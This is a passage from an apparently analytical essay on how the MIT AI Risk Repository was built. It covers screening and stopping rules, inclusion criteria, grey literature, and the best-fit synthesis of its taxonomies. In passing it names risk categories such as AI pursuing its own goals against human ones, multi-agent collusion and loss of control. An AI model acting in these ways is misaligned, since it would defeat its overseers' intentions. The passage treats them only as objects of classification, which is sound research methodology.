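Unsettled vocabulary also affects which documents reviewers miss. Active learning favours records that resemble the relevant ones already found, so a framework written in unfamiliar terms, perhaps by a lawyer or an anthropologist, is likely to rank low. A trial missed in a medical review may be much like the trials that were found, but in a review of AI risks, the lowest-ranked documents are the most likely to contain categories that nobody else has used. At 90% recall, a review that depends on variety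 could therefore lose more than reviewers expect.

This also makes it risky to stop when new documents no longer add anything. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes a version of this idea in which reviewers stop once they have enough evidence for the decision the review informs, even if relevant studies remain. This makes sense for pooled trials, because a few small studies may hardly change the result. For AI risk, the nearest equivalent would be to stop when further frameworks add no new categories. But a model that presents similar documents first could make the categories look complete long before they are.

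### Testing a recall target

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a statistical test that does not depend on the quality of the ranking. Reviewers first choose a target recall, such as 95%, and a confidence level. At some point they stop following the ranking and read a random sample of the unread records. They then work out the smallest number of relevant records that must have been left for recall to be below the target. Next, they calculate the probability that the sample would contain as few relevant records as it did if that many were left. Once this probability is below 5%, they can stop with 95% confidence that they have reached the target.

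In simulations with a target of 95%, this test stopped too early only 3% of the time. It saved 15% of the reading on average, compared with 41% for the less reliable run of 50. In a variant, reviewers treat the latest ranked records as if they were a random sample, which is cautious as long as the ranking is no worse than chance. The variant stopped too early about 1% of the time and saved 17% of the reading.

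The test requires a lot of screening when relevant records are rare. The table applies it to the MIT database search, which supplied 21 documents and left 9,343 records unread. The figures are for a random sample that contains no eligible documents.

| Target recall | Missed documents that would put recall below the target | Random records to read for 95% confidence | Share of the unread records |
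|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | about 7,250 | 78% |
| 90% | 3 | about 5,900 | 63% |
| 80% | 6 | about 3,670 | 39% |
| 50% | 22 | about 1,190 | 13% |

To demonstrate 95% recall, the team would have had to read most of the remaining 9,343 abstracts. But at about 30 seconds per abstract, the rate Campos and colleagues cite, one person could read them all in about 78 hours. Reading 1,190 would take about ten hours and could rule out that the team had missed more than half of the eligible documents in its search results.

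Boetje and van de Schoot avoided statistical rules because applying them requires knowledge that many reviewers lack. Callaghan and colleagues reply that software should do the calculation, and that high-quality systematic reviews should not use arbitrary rules. They accept that a rapid review may stop for lack of time or money if the reviewers also estimate what they might have missed. That seems a reasonable standard for the Repository, which drew on guides to rapid reviews.

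Health organizations remain cautious about excluding unread records. According to Swab (2026), screening tools that do this automatically were not recommended for Cochrane reviews as of July 2025. Some reviewers use them anyway, often without explaining how they decided to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a study of health, social and environmental reviews, found 96 reviews that excluded records automatically, 57 of which gave no stopping rule. Slattery and colleagues did better than most by publishing their rule and reporting a key paper that their first model missed.

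The MIT team could also run a much quicker check. Some of the documents it found by other routes existed before its April 2024 search, and the team could look for them among the 9,343 unread records. Any match would be a document that the search retrieved but the screening missed, and its position in the models' ranking would help explain why. The comparison could not show that recall was high, since other eligible documents may still be unknown.

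## Which documents count as evidence, and what do the rules leave out?

A record is relevant if it meets the review's inclusion and exclusion criteria, the rules that determine which documents the reviewers will use. For the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, the team rejected more than half of the 91 documents it read in full.

Reviewers normally write the criteria into the protocol before they see the search results. Suppose reviewers find ten trials of a drug, and the two with disappointing results followed patients for less than six months. If the reviewers then decide to require six months of follow-up, the drug will look better. The rule is reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether the reviewers would have adopted it if the short trials had been favourable.

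In a review of AI risk frameworks, the criteria influence which categories appear in the synthesis and how common each one seems.

### The MIT criteria

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that mainly propose a new framework of AI risks, covering more than one location and more than one industry. The table lists what they left out.

| What the team excluded | The team's reason | When it set the rule |
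|---|---|---|
| Documents about a single location or sector | It wanted broad classifications | In the protocol |
| Documents about a very specific tool, such as the image generator DALL-E | It wanted broad classifications | In the protocol |
| Documents about one category of risk, such as unfair decisions | It wanted broad classifications | After registration |
| Documents that only cite or discuss existing frameworks | It wanted to copy risks from their original source | In the protocol |
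| Discussions of AI's impacts that specify no risks | It was studying classifications of risk | In the protocol |
| Abstract discussions of sources of risk, and documents about how to assess risk | It wanted only the most relevant documents | After registration |
| Book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols | Pilot searches suggested much more screening for few extra documents | In the protocol |
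| Documents not in English | It lacked the resources to find and translate them | In the protocol |

Several of these rules require judgement, and the list of included documents suggests that the team applied them loosely. *The ethics of ChatGPT* concerns one product, and *The Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a framework for one sector, public administration. One of the four key papers the team used to check its screening is titled *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*. There may be a good reason for each decision, since a paper about ChatGPT can classify risks that apply to many systems. It is harder to explain why the team included a 2023 report on a credit-risk model and a 2024 article on the responsibilities of different stakeholders. The team was looking for classifications of risk, but it found no risk categories it could code in either document.

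The team's checks are weak evidence of how consistently it applied the rules. Two people agreed on 21 of 23 titles and abstracts in a trial round. They later agreed on every full text they both read, but these were only about nine documents, or 10% of the total. Two people who would disagree on one document in five still have a 13% chance of agreeing on all nine.

### Changing the rules after registration

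Slattery and colleagues disclose that they added two exclusion rules that were not in the protocol, one for documents on a single category of risk and one for documents on sources of risk and assessment processes.

Changes like these can be reasonable, because reviewers mapping an unsettled field often understand their question only after reading some of the documents. The first rule also helped keep the workload manageable, since research on algorithmic bias alone could have overwhelmed a small team. The team also had less opportunity to favour a conclusion than the drug reviewers in the example, because no trial result was at stake.

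A team that selects the "most relevant" documents risks selecting those most like what it expected to find. The second rule illustrates this. One of the Repository's two taxonomies classifies risks by their causes, so documents about sources of risk could have helped the team build it. The team excluded such documents only if they were highly abstract, but it included what it calls "high-level frameworks", which describe in broad terms how, when or why risks arise. The boundary between these frameworks and the excluded documents is not obvious.

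By contrast, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by another team working on a similar subject, lists 50 sources of risk alongside its 13 risk categories. These sources include unclear responsibility for harm and difficulty noticing harm.

The same rule also excludes documents about risk assessment, which are numerous enough to have their own review. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic mapping study of frameworks for assessing AI risks. The Repository was not designed to show how organizations check for a risk, so readers who need to know that will have to consult the mapping study.

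Reviewers who change a rule can make the change easier to judge by reporting when they made it and listing the documents it removed. They can also repeat their main counts with those documents put back. A change made during a pilot, before the reviewers have read most of the documents, is less worrying.

### Low coverage does not mean little research

The rule against single-category documents strongly affects the Repository's coverage figures, the percentages of documents that mention each risk. A risk that only specialists study can enter the Repository only if a broader framework includes it.

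AI welfare is the clearest case of what the rules leave out. Only two of the Repository's 74 documents (3%) cover it: a 2016 literature review and the taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues. They probably supplied just three of the 1,725 risk entries, because every percentage Slattery and colleagues give for this subdomain is a multiple of one third. Slattery and colleagues also cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 paper by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, but it is not one of the 74 documents. A strict reading of the rule would exclude it because it covers only one category of risk.

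Uuk and colleagues did not require documents to contain a framework, so an academic paper about a single large-scale risk was eligible for their review. One of their 13 categories, "harms to non-humans", covers large-scale harm to animals and the development of AI that can suffer. These harms entered the Repository through their taxonomy, which the Repository counts as one document, however many of the 86 papers it draws on discuss them.

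Suppose the Repository had accepted ten specialist papers on AI welfare that mentioned no other risk. Coverage of AI welfare would rise from 2 of 74 documents (3%) to 12 of 84 (14%). Coverage of unfair discrimination would fall from 63% to about 55%, even though the same number of documents covered it. The percentages would then mix the contents of broad frameworks with the number of specialist papers on each topic. This is also an argument for excluding specialist papers, because doing so gives each percentage a clear but narrow meaning: the share of broad frameworks that include a given risk.

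One specialist document that was included has influenced how the Repository describes multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. Five documents (7%) cover these risks. One of them, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, covers only that subdomain and so appears to break the rule. It sorts the problems into failures to coordinate, conflict, and collusion. The first version of the Repository had 23 subdomains and none for multi-agent risks. The current version has a 24th, whose description draws heavily on Hammond's paper.

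Including the paper was probably right, because it contains a detailed classification that applies across industries, and the Repository's taxonomy did not yet have a category for multi-agent risk. But the rule is partly circular, because whether a document covers "one category" depends on how finely the reviewers have already divided the field. A strict reading would have excluded a document that helped define a new category. The reviewers have not included any specialist document on AI welfare in the same way.

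Counting risk entries rather than documents also changes which subjects look neglected. Multi-agent risks and false or misleading information each make up 3% of the entries, but 37% of documents cover false or misleading information, five times as many as cover multi-agent risks. A few documents that treat a subject in detail can produce as many entries as a large number that mention it briefly.

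The low figures for AI welfare and multi-agent risks therefore show gaps in broad frameworks. Knowing about these gaps is useful to someone writing a new framework or a company using an existing one as a checklist. A funder who wants to know whether a topic lacks research would need to search for research on that topic. Including or excluding a single document that mentions a risk also changes that risk's coverage by more than a percentage point.

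Coverage also does not measure importance, which members of the same research group have studied separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

### Judging the quality of a framework

Reviewers use eligibility criteria to decide whether a document is of the right kind. In a separate step, called quality appraisal, they judge how well the work was done, as reviewers of trials do when they assess risk of bias. Reviewers can then exclude weak studies, give them less weight, or repeat the analysis without them to see whether the conclusion changes.

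The checklists for trials do not fit a conceptual framework, but reviewers could still ask whether its authors define risk, explain how they arrived at their categories, and base those categories on a systematic search or some other stated body of evidence. Slattery and colleagues recorded information on all three points:

- Twelve of the 74 documents (16%) explicitly define risk.
- Forty-two (57%) describe their method in some detail, while 32 do not.
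- Seven (9%) are systematic reviews. Another 20 are narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature, and seven used expert consultation.

Definitions of risk have become more common, appearing in three of the 43 documents in the first version and nine of the 31 added later. The twelve definitions differ, though seven combine the probability of an event or harm with its severity or consequences. A UK government report counts any potential harmful outcome as a risk, without mentioning probability. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* defines risk as "the impact of uncertainty on objectives", which could include unexpected benefits and depends on whose objectives are meant.

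A reviewer could also judge a framework's structure. Slattery and colleagues criticize existing AI risk classifications for falling short of a 2013 guide to building taxonomies, because their categories overlap, leave things out or multiply unnecessarily. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains in their own taxonomy overlap, so it would also fail a strict test. Some overlap may be unavoidable when one event, such as an AI-generated disinformation campaign, involves both misinformation and misuse.

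Neither the Repository team nor Uuk and colleagues describe excluding poor-quality documents or giving them less weight. Uuk's team calls its work purely descriptive and does not judge whether the risks are plausible. The Repository's coverage figures count each document with codable risks equally, whether or not its authors explain where their categories came from. One of those documents is McLean and co-workers' systematic review of artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across many tasks). According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), they followed the PRISMA guidelines and derived six categories of risk from 16 articles.

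Readers can use the Repository's published tables to test the effect of a quality rule. If the team had kept only the twelve documents that define risk, it would still have covered 22 of the 24 subdomains, missing only AI welfare and unequal performance across groups, such as a language model that works worse in some languages. Twelve of the documents the rule would have excluded cover unequal performance, so it would have removed a widely recognized problem. It would also have removed the starting frameworks for both of the Repository's taxonomies. The share of documents covering AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones would have risen from 49% to 67% (eight of twelve).

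Excluding documents on quality grounds would be a poor choice for a catalogue, because a framework with no stated method can still include a real risk that others omit. Quality matters more for the percentages, because they give each document equal weight as a guide to what the field considers a risk. The team could add columns to its public database showing whether each document defines risk and describes its method. Users could then filter the documents and see which figures change.

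## How should reviewers treat preprints, company reports and forum posts?

Documents issued outside commercial publishing, such as preprints, government reports, company papers and conference abstracts, are usually called grey literature. *Gray Literature in Evaluating Effectiveness in Digital Health* cites a common definition under which a document is grey if publishing is not the main activity of the organization that produced it. Blogs and social media posts are borderline, and some researchers call them "gray data". More than half of the documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository are grey.

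### Why health reviewers look beyond journals

Health reviewers search grey literature mainly because journals favour positive results. Suppose 40 teams each test a drug that does nothing. By chance, about one will find a statistically significant benefit. If journals publish that trial and reject most of the other 39, a reviewer who reads only journals may conclude that the drug works.

*Searching for studies*, a guide for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews on social policy, describes a Cochrane review of five studies of this bias. All five found larger treatment effects in published trials than in trials from the grey literature. The guide also notes that the largest and most rigorous experiment on multisystemic therapy, a treatment for young people with serious behavioural problems, had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or a book.

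Grey sources supply about 10% of the studies in Cochrane reviews, according to the same guide. *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, a study of child health reviews, reports that there is limited evidence on how often these sources change a review's result. *How comprehensive is comprehensive?* found that only about two-fifths of systematic reviews actively sought anything other than journal articles.

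This reason for searching grey literature applies only loosely to AI risk, because a framework has no positive or negative result. Reviewers need it because much of the field's work never reaches a journal. Governments and companies publish on their own websites, and many computer scientists post a preprint and then move on to the next paper or submit to a conference.

### The document mix in the Repository

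Slattery and colleagues count 25 peer-reviewed articles among the 74 documents, which is generous because their own reference list cites seven of them as preprints, including the taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues and Hammond's paper on multi-agent risks. Their list of documents also labels IBM's AI Risk Atlas as a website, but the totals match only if it is counted as a preprint.

| Type | Published count | Count after moving the seven | Found by the database search |
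|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed articles | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Preprints (with IBM's website) | 26 | 33 | 9 |
| Conference papers | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Reports | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The database search found none of the reports. Thirteen came from recommendations by experts and other people, and two came from citation searching. If the team had searched only databases, the review would have included no reports, even though it accepted them.

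A document's type is also a poor guide to who wrote it. Only one of the 15 reports came from a company, the insurer Allianz. Fifteen of the 74 documents have a first author who works in industry, but 13 of those are preprints, articles or conference papers. A reviewer who excluded "company reports" to avoid commercial influence would remove very little of it.

### What other teams accepted

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and co-workers accepted reports, working papers, books, book chapters and dissertations, as well as articles and conference papers. They excluded blogs, websites, podcasts, magazines, newspapers and speeches because they wanted to know how academics use the idea of systemic risk. They add that they had not found such sources useful. Slattery's team rejected book chapters and theses, so a dissertation on AI risk could qualify for Uuk's review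 but not for Slattery's.

The rule does not quite fit its stated reason, since think tanks and companies publish reports and working papers too, not just universities. It probably had little effect, because the three databases the team searched mainly hold published scholarship, and the team describes no separate search for reports. Reviewers who accept a type of document also have to search the places where authors post it.

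Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) conducted a scoping review of AI ethics guidelines. Like reviewers of AI risk, they had to find documents that no scholarly database holds. They planned their search in a protocol adapted from PRISMA, tested it on a pilot, and found 84 documents, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies.

The search for "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" began with four "link hubs", web pages where others had collected AI guidelines. The reviewers then ran six Google queries, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". For each query, they followed every link in the first 30 results and read articles that mentioned guidelines to trace the originals. From the 31st result to the 200th, they looked only for the guidelines themselves. They then searched the text and references of every eligible document until they found no new ones, and kept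 watching for new publications until 23 April 2019.

| Step | Documents added |
|---|---|
| Four link hubs | 27 |
| Google, results 1 to 30 of each query | 13 |
| Google, results 31 to 200 of each query | 15 |
| Citations in eligible documents | 17 |
| Monitoring after the search | 12 |

The first 180 Google results yielded 13 documents and the next 1,020 yielded 15, so later results were much less productive. But a team that stopped at the 30th result of each search would have missed 15 documents, or 18% of the final set, except for any it later found through citations. The link hubs were the most productive source, although they reflect the interests of whoever compiled them.

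### Forum posts

None of these three teams collected forum posts, but some influential writing on AI risk has appeared only in that form. One example is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a widely cited account of two ways people could lose control of AI. It is a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) treated forum posts as literature. It analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, along with blogs, reports and wikis, to see how the field was growing and dividing into subfields. Posts outnumbered papers three to one. That ratio exaggerates the forum's share of the research, since a post can be a few paragraphs long, but a reviewer who reads only papers will miss a large part of the discussion.

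The collection also shows why posts are hard to review. Their quality is uneven, some authors use pseudonyms, and the same post can appear on more than one site. Kirchner and colleagues chose which blogs to include, and another team might have chosen others. They worked from dated snapshots, which make the collection easier to check because they preserve the text even if an author later edits or deletes a post.

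For a review of risk frameworks, screening thousands of forum posts would probably be a poor use of time, because few contain a structured classification. Reviewers could instead include posts that eligible documents cite, using other authors' judgement as a rough filter. This would find Christiano's post if any framework cites it. It would still miss new posts and those from outside the usual circles, so the review should state that it covered forums only through citations.

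### Practical problems and their remedies

No common index covers what governments, companies and campaign groups publish about AI. Seven of the reports in the Repository are missing even from Google Scholar. Slattery and colleagues took their citation counts from Google Scholar, so these reports could not appear in the list of most cited documents, however influential they were. Reviewers can search the websites of organizations chosen in advance and log every site, query and date, along with how many results they read and which ones they kept.

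Specialized datasets are beginning to fill part of this gap. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) describes a project that mapped over 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. The documents came from AGORA, a dataset associated with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Reviewers who search AGORA are using a defined source that others can also search, but they are relying on its creators' selection criteria.

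Another drawback of general search engines is that they personalise their results. Jobin and colleagues logged out of their accounts, erased their cookies and history, and used private browsing. Those steps limit the influence of past searches but not of location, so a search engine may still rank pages differently in Zurich, where the team worked, than in Singapore. Two reviewers in different countries could run the same queries on the same day and report how far their results agree. They should also save the list of links, since nobody can recreate an old ranking.

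Organizations can change a web page at any time. The 84 documents in Jobin's review include Google's AI principles, which then listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 Google replaced those principles with a version without that list. Anyone who checks the review against Google's current principles will find a different text.

Google announced its revision, but many changes to web pages are harder to notice. Slattery and colleagues' reference for IBM's AI Risk Atlas gives no date, version number or date of access. If IBM merges or adds risks, readers cannot tell from the reference which list the team used. The Repository partly guards against this problem by recording the wording of the entries that the team extracted. For complete protection, reviewers can easily save each page with a public service such as the Internet Archive and cite the dated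 copy.

Archiving also keeps documents available after their web pages disappear. Another of Jobin's documents, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in October 2016, three months before a new administration took office and replaced the White House website. Readers can still find the report because the US National Archives preserved the old site. Companies and campaign groups that close usually have no comparable archive to preserve their sites.

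Even when every version of a document is still available, reviewers have to decide which ones to use. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a second draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design* and later a "first edition", and Jobin and colleagues counted both. Slattery and colleagues included both the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report and the full 2025 version. Counting both versions or only one may be defensible, but the protocol should contain a rule, such as using the latest version available on the search date and counting an earlier one only if its categories differ. Without a rule, reviewers can count the same text twice, including when a preprint also appears in a journal.

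Reviewers should also record version numbers and dates in the database. Slattery and colleagues date a UK government paper on frontier AI to 2023 in one table and 2024 in another, and their dates for a paper on AI scientists are similarly inconsistent. Versions of preprints are easier to track than versions of web pages, because servers such as arXiv keep a dated copy of each one.

### Authors with something to sell

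Companies know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they may also prefer some descriptions of a problem to others. In the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, data protection offices and non-profit organizations were the main advocates of audits as a way to make AI more transparent, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. This difference shows that the mix of authors can affect what a review finds. It does not prove that companies were protecting themselves, since engineers may think of engineering solutions first.

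A checklist can help reviewers notice such influences. The best-known for grey literature is AACODS, which Jess Tyndall of Flinders University published in 2010. The name stands for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Reviewers ask who wrote the document and what they know about the subject, whether it gives its methods and sources, and what it leaves out. They also consider what interests the authors have, when they wrote it, and whether it adds anything.

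The 2018 Allianz report shows why the answers are more useful than a single grade. Allianz is a large insurer, so it has authority on legal liability. Slattery and colleagues cite its report on how hard it is to decide who is responsible when an AI system fails. The report is weaker on objectivity, because insurers sell cover against many of the risks they describe. Its date also matters, because it appeared four years before ChatGPT. A reviewer could reasonably rely on the report for liability and give it little weight on language models.

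AACODS was not designed for conceptual frameworks, and it has no total score or pass mark, so two reviewers can disagree about the same document. Reviewers should publish their answers to its questions with the database. They should also apply the same questions to journal articles, whose authors can also have commercial interests. Six of the Repository's documents have a first author at Google DeepMind, but none is a company report in the usual sense. One of them, a conference paper, was the starting framework for the domain taxonomy.

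### Do company safety frameworks and system cards qualify?

In the first version of their paper (2024), Slattery and colleagues wrote that their collection had no documents from the most influential AI companies except Google DeepMind and ByteDance. They noted that one DeepMind-led paper had co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. The current collection still has no documents with a first author at OpenAI or Anthropic.

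OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out which dangerous capabilities each company will test its models for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Slattery and colleagues cite all three, but say that industry frameworks often cover only a narrow set of risks.

It is debatable whether such documents meet the Repository's criteria. The documents apply across countries and industries, and they sort risks into categories. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. But the documents mainly describe how a company will assess and manage risks, and the team excludes documents that focus on risk assessment.

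In December 2025 the team added a risk management framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which suggests that this exclusion is not absolute. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, that framework has six stages, from identifying risks to governance, and only the first classifies risks. Its four classes are misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. These are much broader than OpenAI's three categories, which may explain the decision. But breadth cannot be a strict requirement either, because Hammond's paper covers only multi-agent risks. The team could reasonably include or exclude the American companies' frameworks, but stating its decision and the reason for it would help readers.

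System cards, which companies publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards, are harder to include. The rule against documents about very specific tools would exclude them, because each one concerns a particular model. Yet the GPT-4 system card, from March 2023, discusses a dozen kinds of risk, from false statements to economic disruption, many of which also apply to other language models. The team did include an article on the ethics of ChatGPT, which is also a specific tool.

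If reviewers accepted every system card, a few companies would soon dominate the collection, since they issue new cards with each major model and reuse much of the text. Reviewers could avoid this by taking only the latest card from each company. They could also keep the cards in a separate group, because a list of what a company tests is different from a list of what its authors think could go wrong. The Repository includes neither kind of document, so its coverage figures provide little information about which risks OpenAI and Anthropic recognize.

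### What grey literature adds and what it costs

The case for including grey literature in AI risk reviews is strong. If Slattery and colleagues had kept only articles and conference papers, they would have had 26 documents (by the corrected count) instead of 74. They would have lost four of the five documents by government bodies, one of the two that cover AI welfare, and the paper behind the newest subdomain. They would also have lost an analysis of 135 real chatbot incidents by the non-profit MITRE, which is better grounded in observation than many narrative reviews in journals.

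Peer reviewers catch errors, and a preprint or company website may have had no outside reader, which is the usual objection to including such documents. But excluding grey literature for this reason would remove most of the documents that explicitly define risk. Of those twelve documents, five are reports, six are preprints by the corrected count, and only one is a journal article. In this field, then, peer review has not produced clearer frameworks on the one point that is easy to count. A definition is only one sign of careful work, however, and the reports may do well because government agencies and standards bodies are used to defining their terms.

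Repeatability is a more serious objection. Jobin and colleagues accept that, despite their precautions, their search was less repeatable and more open to bias than a search of scholarly databases. But database searches are often poorly reported. *Compliance of systematic reviews in veterinary journals* found that 11% of reviews reported no search strategy and another 84% gave search terms without enough detail to repeat the search. A search of company websites with a complete log and archived copies is easier to check than a database search with no reported strategy.

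## How does best-fit framework synthesis turn many risk lists into one?

Once reviewers have extracted the risk entries from their documents, they need one set of categories to sort them into. Slattery and colleagues built both of the Repository's taxonomies by best-fit framework synthesis. For each taxonomy, they coded the entries against an existing framework and revised the framework where entries did not fit. Their results depend partly on which frameworks they started from and how readily they changed them.

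### Where the method came from

Researchers at the University of Sheffield developed best-fit framework synthesis while assessing ways to prevent colorectal cancer. They needed to know how adults felt about taking preventive agents such as aspirin, vitamins and calcium, but had little time to build categories from scratch. *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis* (Carroll, Booth and Cooper, 2011) describes how they looked for a ready-made model instead.

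The reviewers found a model of women's attitudes to taking vitamin and mineral supplements in a 2002 report on marketing them to poor people in Bolivia. The report covered a different population and only some of the same products, but the behaviour was similar enough. The reviewers took 14 themes from the model and coded the findings of 20 studies from North America, Australia and Europe against them.

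Much of the material fitted the existing themes, but the reviewers found very little on cost and access, perhaps because the studies came from richer countries. They added age, gender and the physical properties of the agents, and expanded a vague theme called "personal factors" to include people's health and past experience. The Bolivian model ran in a straight line from feeling a need, through a decision, to use. In the revised model, people could return to the decision, for example after side effects.

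At first, the two people coding the data sometimes put the same finding under different themes. They solved this by defining every theme, a step that became part of the method.

### The method in seven steps

The Sheffield team had found the Bolivian model through trial-and-error searching and later acknowledged that this was not transparent. In *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013) set out a stricter version, using a review of employees' views on workplace programmes to stop smoking. Their procedure can be laid out in seven steps:

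1. Define the question.
2. Run two separate searches, each with its own inclusion criteria. One looks for published models and theories, the other for the studies that will supply the data.
3. Reduce the models to a list of themes, the starting framework, and define each theme.
4. Code the data against the starting framework.
5. Sort the data that did not fit into new themes by thematic analysis, which builds categories upward from the data.
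6. Combine the new themes with the starting themes that the data supported, then return to the data to work out how the themes are related.
7. Test the result by explaining how it differs from the starting framework, looking for contradictory evidence, and checking whether it would change without the weaker studies.

In the smoking review, the search for models returned 433 records and led to five suitable publications, based on three theories of health behaviour. The reviewers saw no empirical reason to prefer one, so they combined all five. No single publication would have supplied every theme. The other search led to 15 studies, which supported all the starting themes. The reviewers added six more themes, about employers' responsibilities and practical features of the programmes. Leaving out three poorly reported studies would not have removed any theme.

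This procedure is fast because reviewers only have to interpret closely the evidence that does not fit the starting model, but this also gives them a reason to overlook such evidence. In *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, Dixon-Woods (2011) warned that reviewers who have invested heavily in a starting model may neglect evidence that fundamentally challenges it.

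### The causal taxonomy: from eight pathways to three questions

The MIT team needed two taxonomies because the documents it reviewed classified risks at different levels. Some described in general terms how a risk arises, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others named specific problems, such as "Noisy Training Data". Categories from one kind of list did not fit well into the other, so the team coded entries against one taxonomy of causes and another of hazards and harms.

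For the causes, it started from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy asked when an AI system became dangerous and what made it so, which gives eight pathways:

| When the system became dangerous | On purpose | By mistake | Through its environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
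| Before deployment | A | C | E | G |
| After deployment | B | D | F | H |

Pathway B includes using a language model to write fake news for political gain, and pathway H includes systems that become dangerous by improving themselves after their release.

The column headings mix whether the danger came from inside or outside the system with whether anyone intended it. To make the pathways usable for coding, the team split them into cause, intent and timing, and allowed answers such as "both" and "unclear". Four options for cause, five for intent and four for timing gave 80 possible combinations.

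Three authors then coded a sample of entries. They replaced "cause" with "actor" because "cause" was too broad: intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. They wanted separate options for "other" and "ambiguous" because one document mentioned aliens, which are neither human nor AI, but not ambiguous. They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor, because coders had used it only when nobody was acting.

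After two authors had coded another sample, the team cut each category to three options (two main ones and "other"), which left 27 combinations. In the third round, four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme. One objected that the term "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since a gun can kill someone without being an actor. The team replaced it with "entity" and wrote fuller, less circular definitions of intent.

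None of the eight original pathways was both internal and intentional, because the team had translated "independently" as internal and unintentional. Separating cause from intent allowed that combination. In the current database, coders classed 51% of the entries about AI pursuing its own goals as caused by AI and intentional, where "intentional" means that the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal.

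Cutting the number of options made coding easier, but it again put different cases under one label. Under entity, "other" now covers both risks caused by something that is neither human nor AI and risks whose cause the author left unclear. Under timing, a quarter of the entries are "other", and users cannot tell whether the author described a risk that spans both periods or gave no timing.

The change from "cause" to "entity" also affected what the category measures. In its first definitions, the team gave "AI is trained with incomplete data" as an example of an external cause. In the current version, coders attributed 71% of entries about unfair discrimination to AI, although people choose the data that often produce such bias. They attributed 42% of all entries to AI and 38% to humans. These figures describe how authors presented the risks, so they are not a sound basis for deciding whether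 to regulate developers or redesign models.

### The domain taxonomy: from six areas to seven domains

For hazards and harms, Slattery and colleagues started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) by Laura Weidinger and co-workers at Google DeepMind. It has six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The team lists 20 subcategories under these areas.

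One author coded 100 entries, discussed the misfits with a colleague and revised the framework. The same author then coded another 100, rechecked the first batch and consulted three colleagues. Finally, the author coded the remaining 577 entries and presented the result to all the co-authors.

| Version | Entries examined | Domains | Subdomains | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting framework | None | 6 | 20 | |
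| After the first round | 100 | 7 | 24 | A seventh domain for AI capability and safety; new subdomains including security, competitive pressure and governance failure |
| After the second round | 200 | 7 | 22 | Labels broadened beyond language models; some subdomains merged |
| After the third round | 777 | 7 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities separated from AI pursuing its own goals |
| Current version | 1,725 | 7 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

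The third round split one subdomain into two, separating what a system does from what it is able to do. A system may act against its developers' wishes without being able to cause great harm, and a model that can help design a weapon may do exactly what its user wants.

The notes lack explanations for some changes. They list AI welfare as an addition from the second round, but the version from the first round already contains "AI sentience and rights". That version also has a subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which is missing from the next version, and the list of changes does not include its removal. In the current descriptions, these weapons fall mainly under misuse because people usually decide to deploy them, though the descriptions also include failures from poor reliability. That is a sensible decision, but another team could not tell from the notes when or why it was made.

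The synthesis also discarded the distinction between observed and anticipated risks. Weidinger and co-workers marked each subcategory as one or the other, and the MIT team's table lists ten of each, but neither MIT taxonomy includes these labels. The causal taxonomy's timing category records only whether a risk arises before or after deployment.

When the MIT team coded the Weidinger paper, its starting framework, against the current taxonomy, it marked 13 of the 24 subdomains. The other 11 are additions. By the team's rounded percentages, the 13 subdomains contain about 57% of the coded entries and the additions about 42%. The 57% overstates how well the starting framework fit, because the team widened some of the original categories. For example, Weidinger's subcategory on helping to write code for cyberattacks became a subdomain that also covers weapons and mass harm.

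In both Sheffield reviews, the starting framework was a useful base for coding, and in the smoking review it fit most of the evidence. The MIT team's starting framework also fit most of the material, but a much larger part of the final structure came from what didn't fit than in the Sheffield reviews. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2011 that when a framework fits only a small share of the data, thematic analysis becomes the main method and much of the time saving is lost. The MIT team's domain taxonomy is some way from that point, but it is more of a hybrid than the phrase "adapted from an existing framework" suggests.

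### One entry that did not fit

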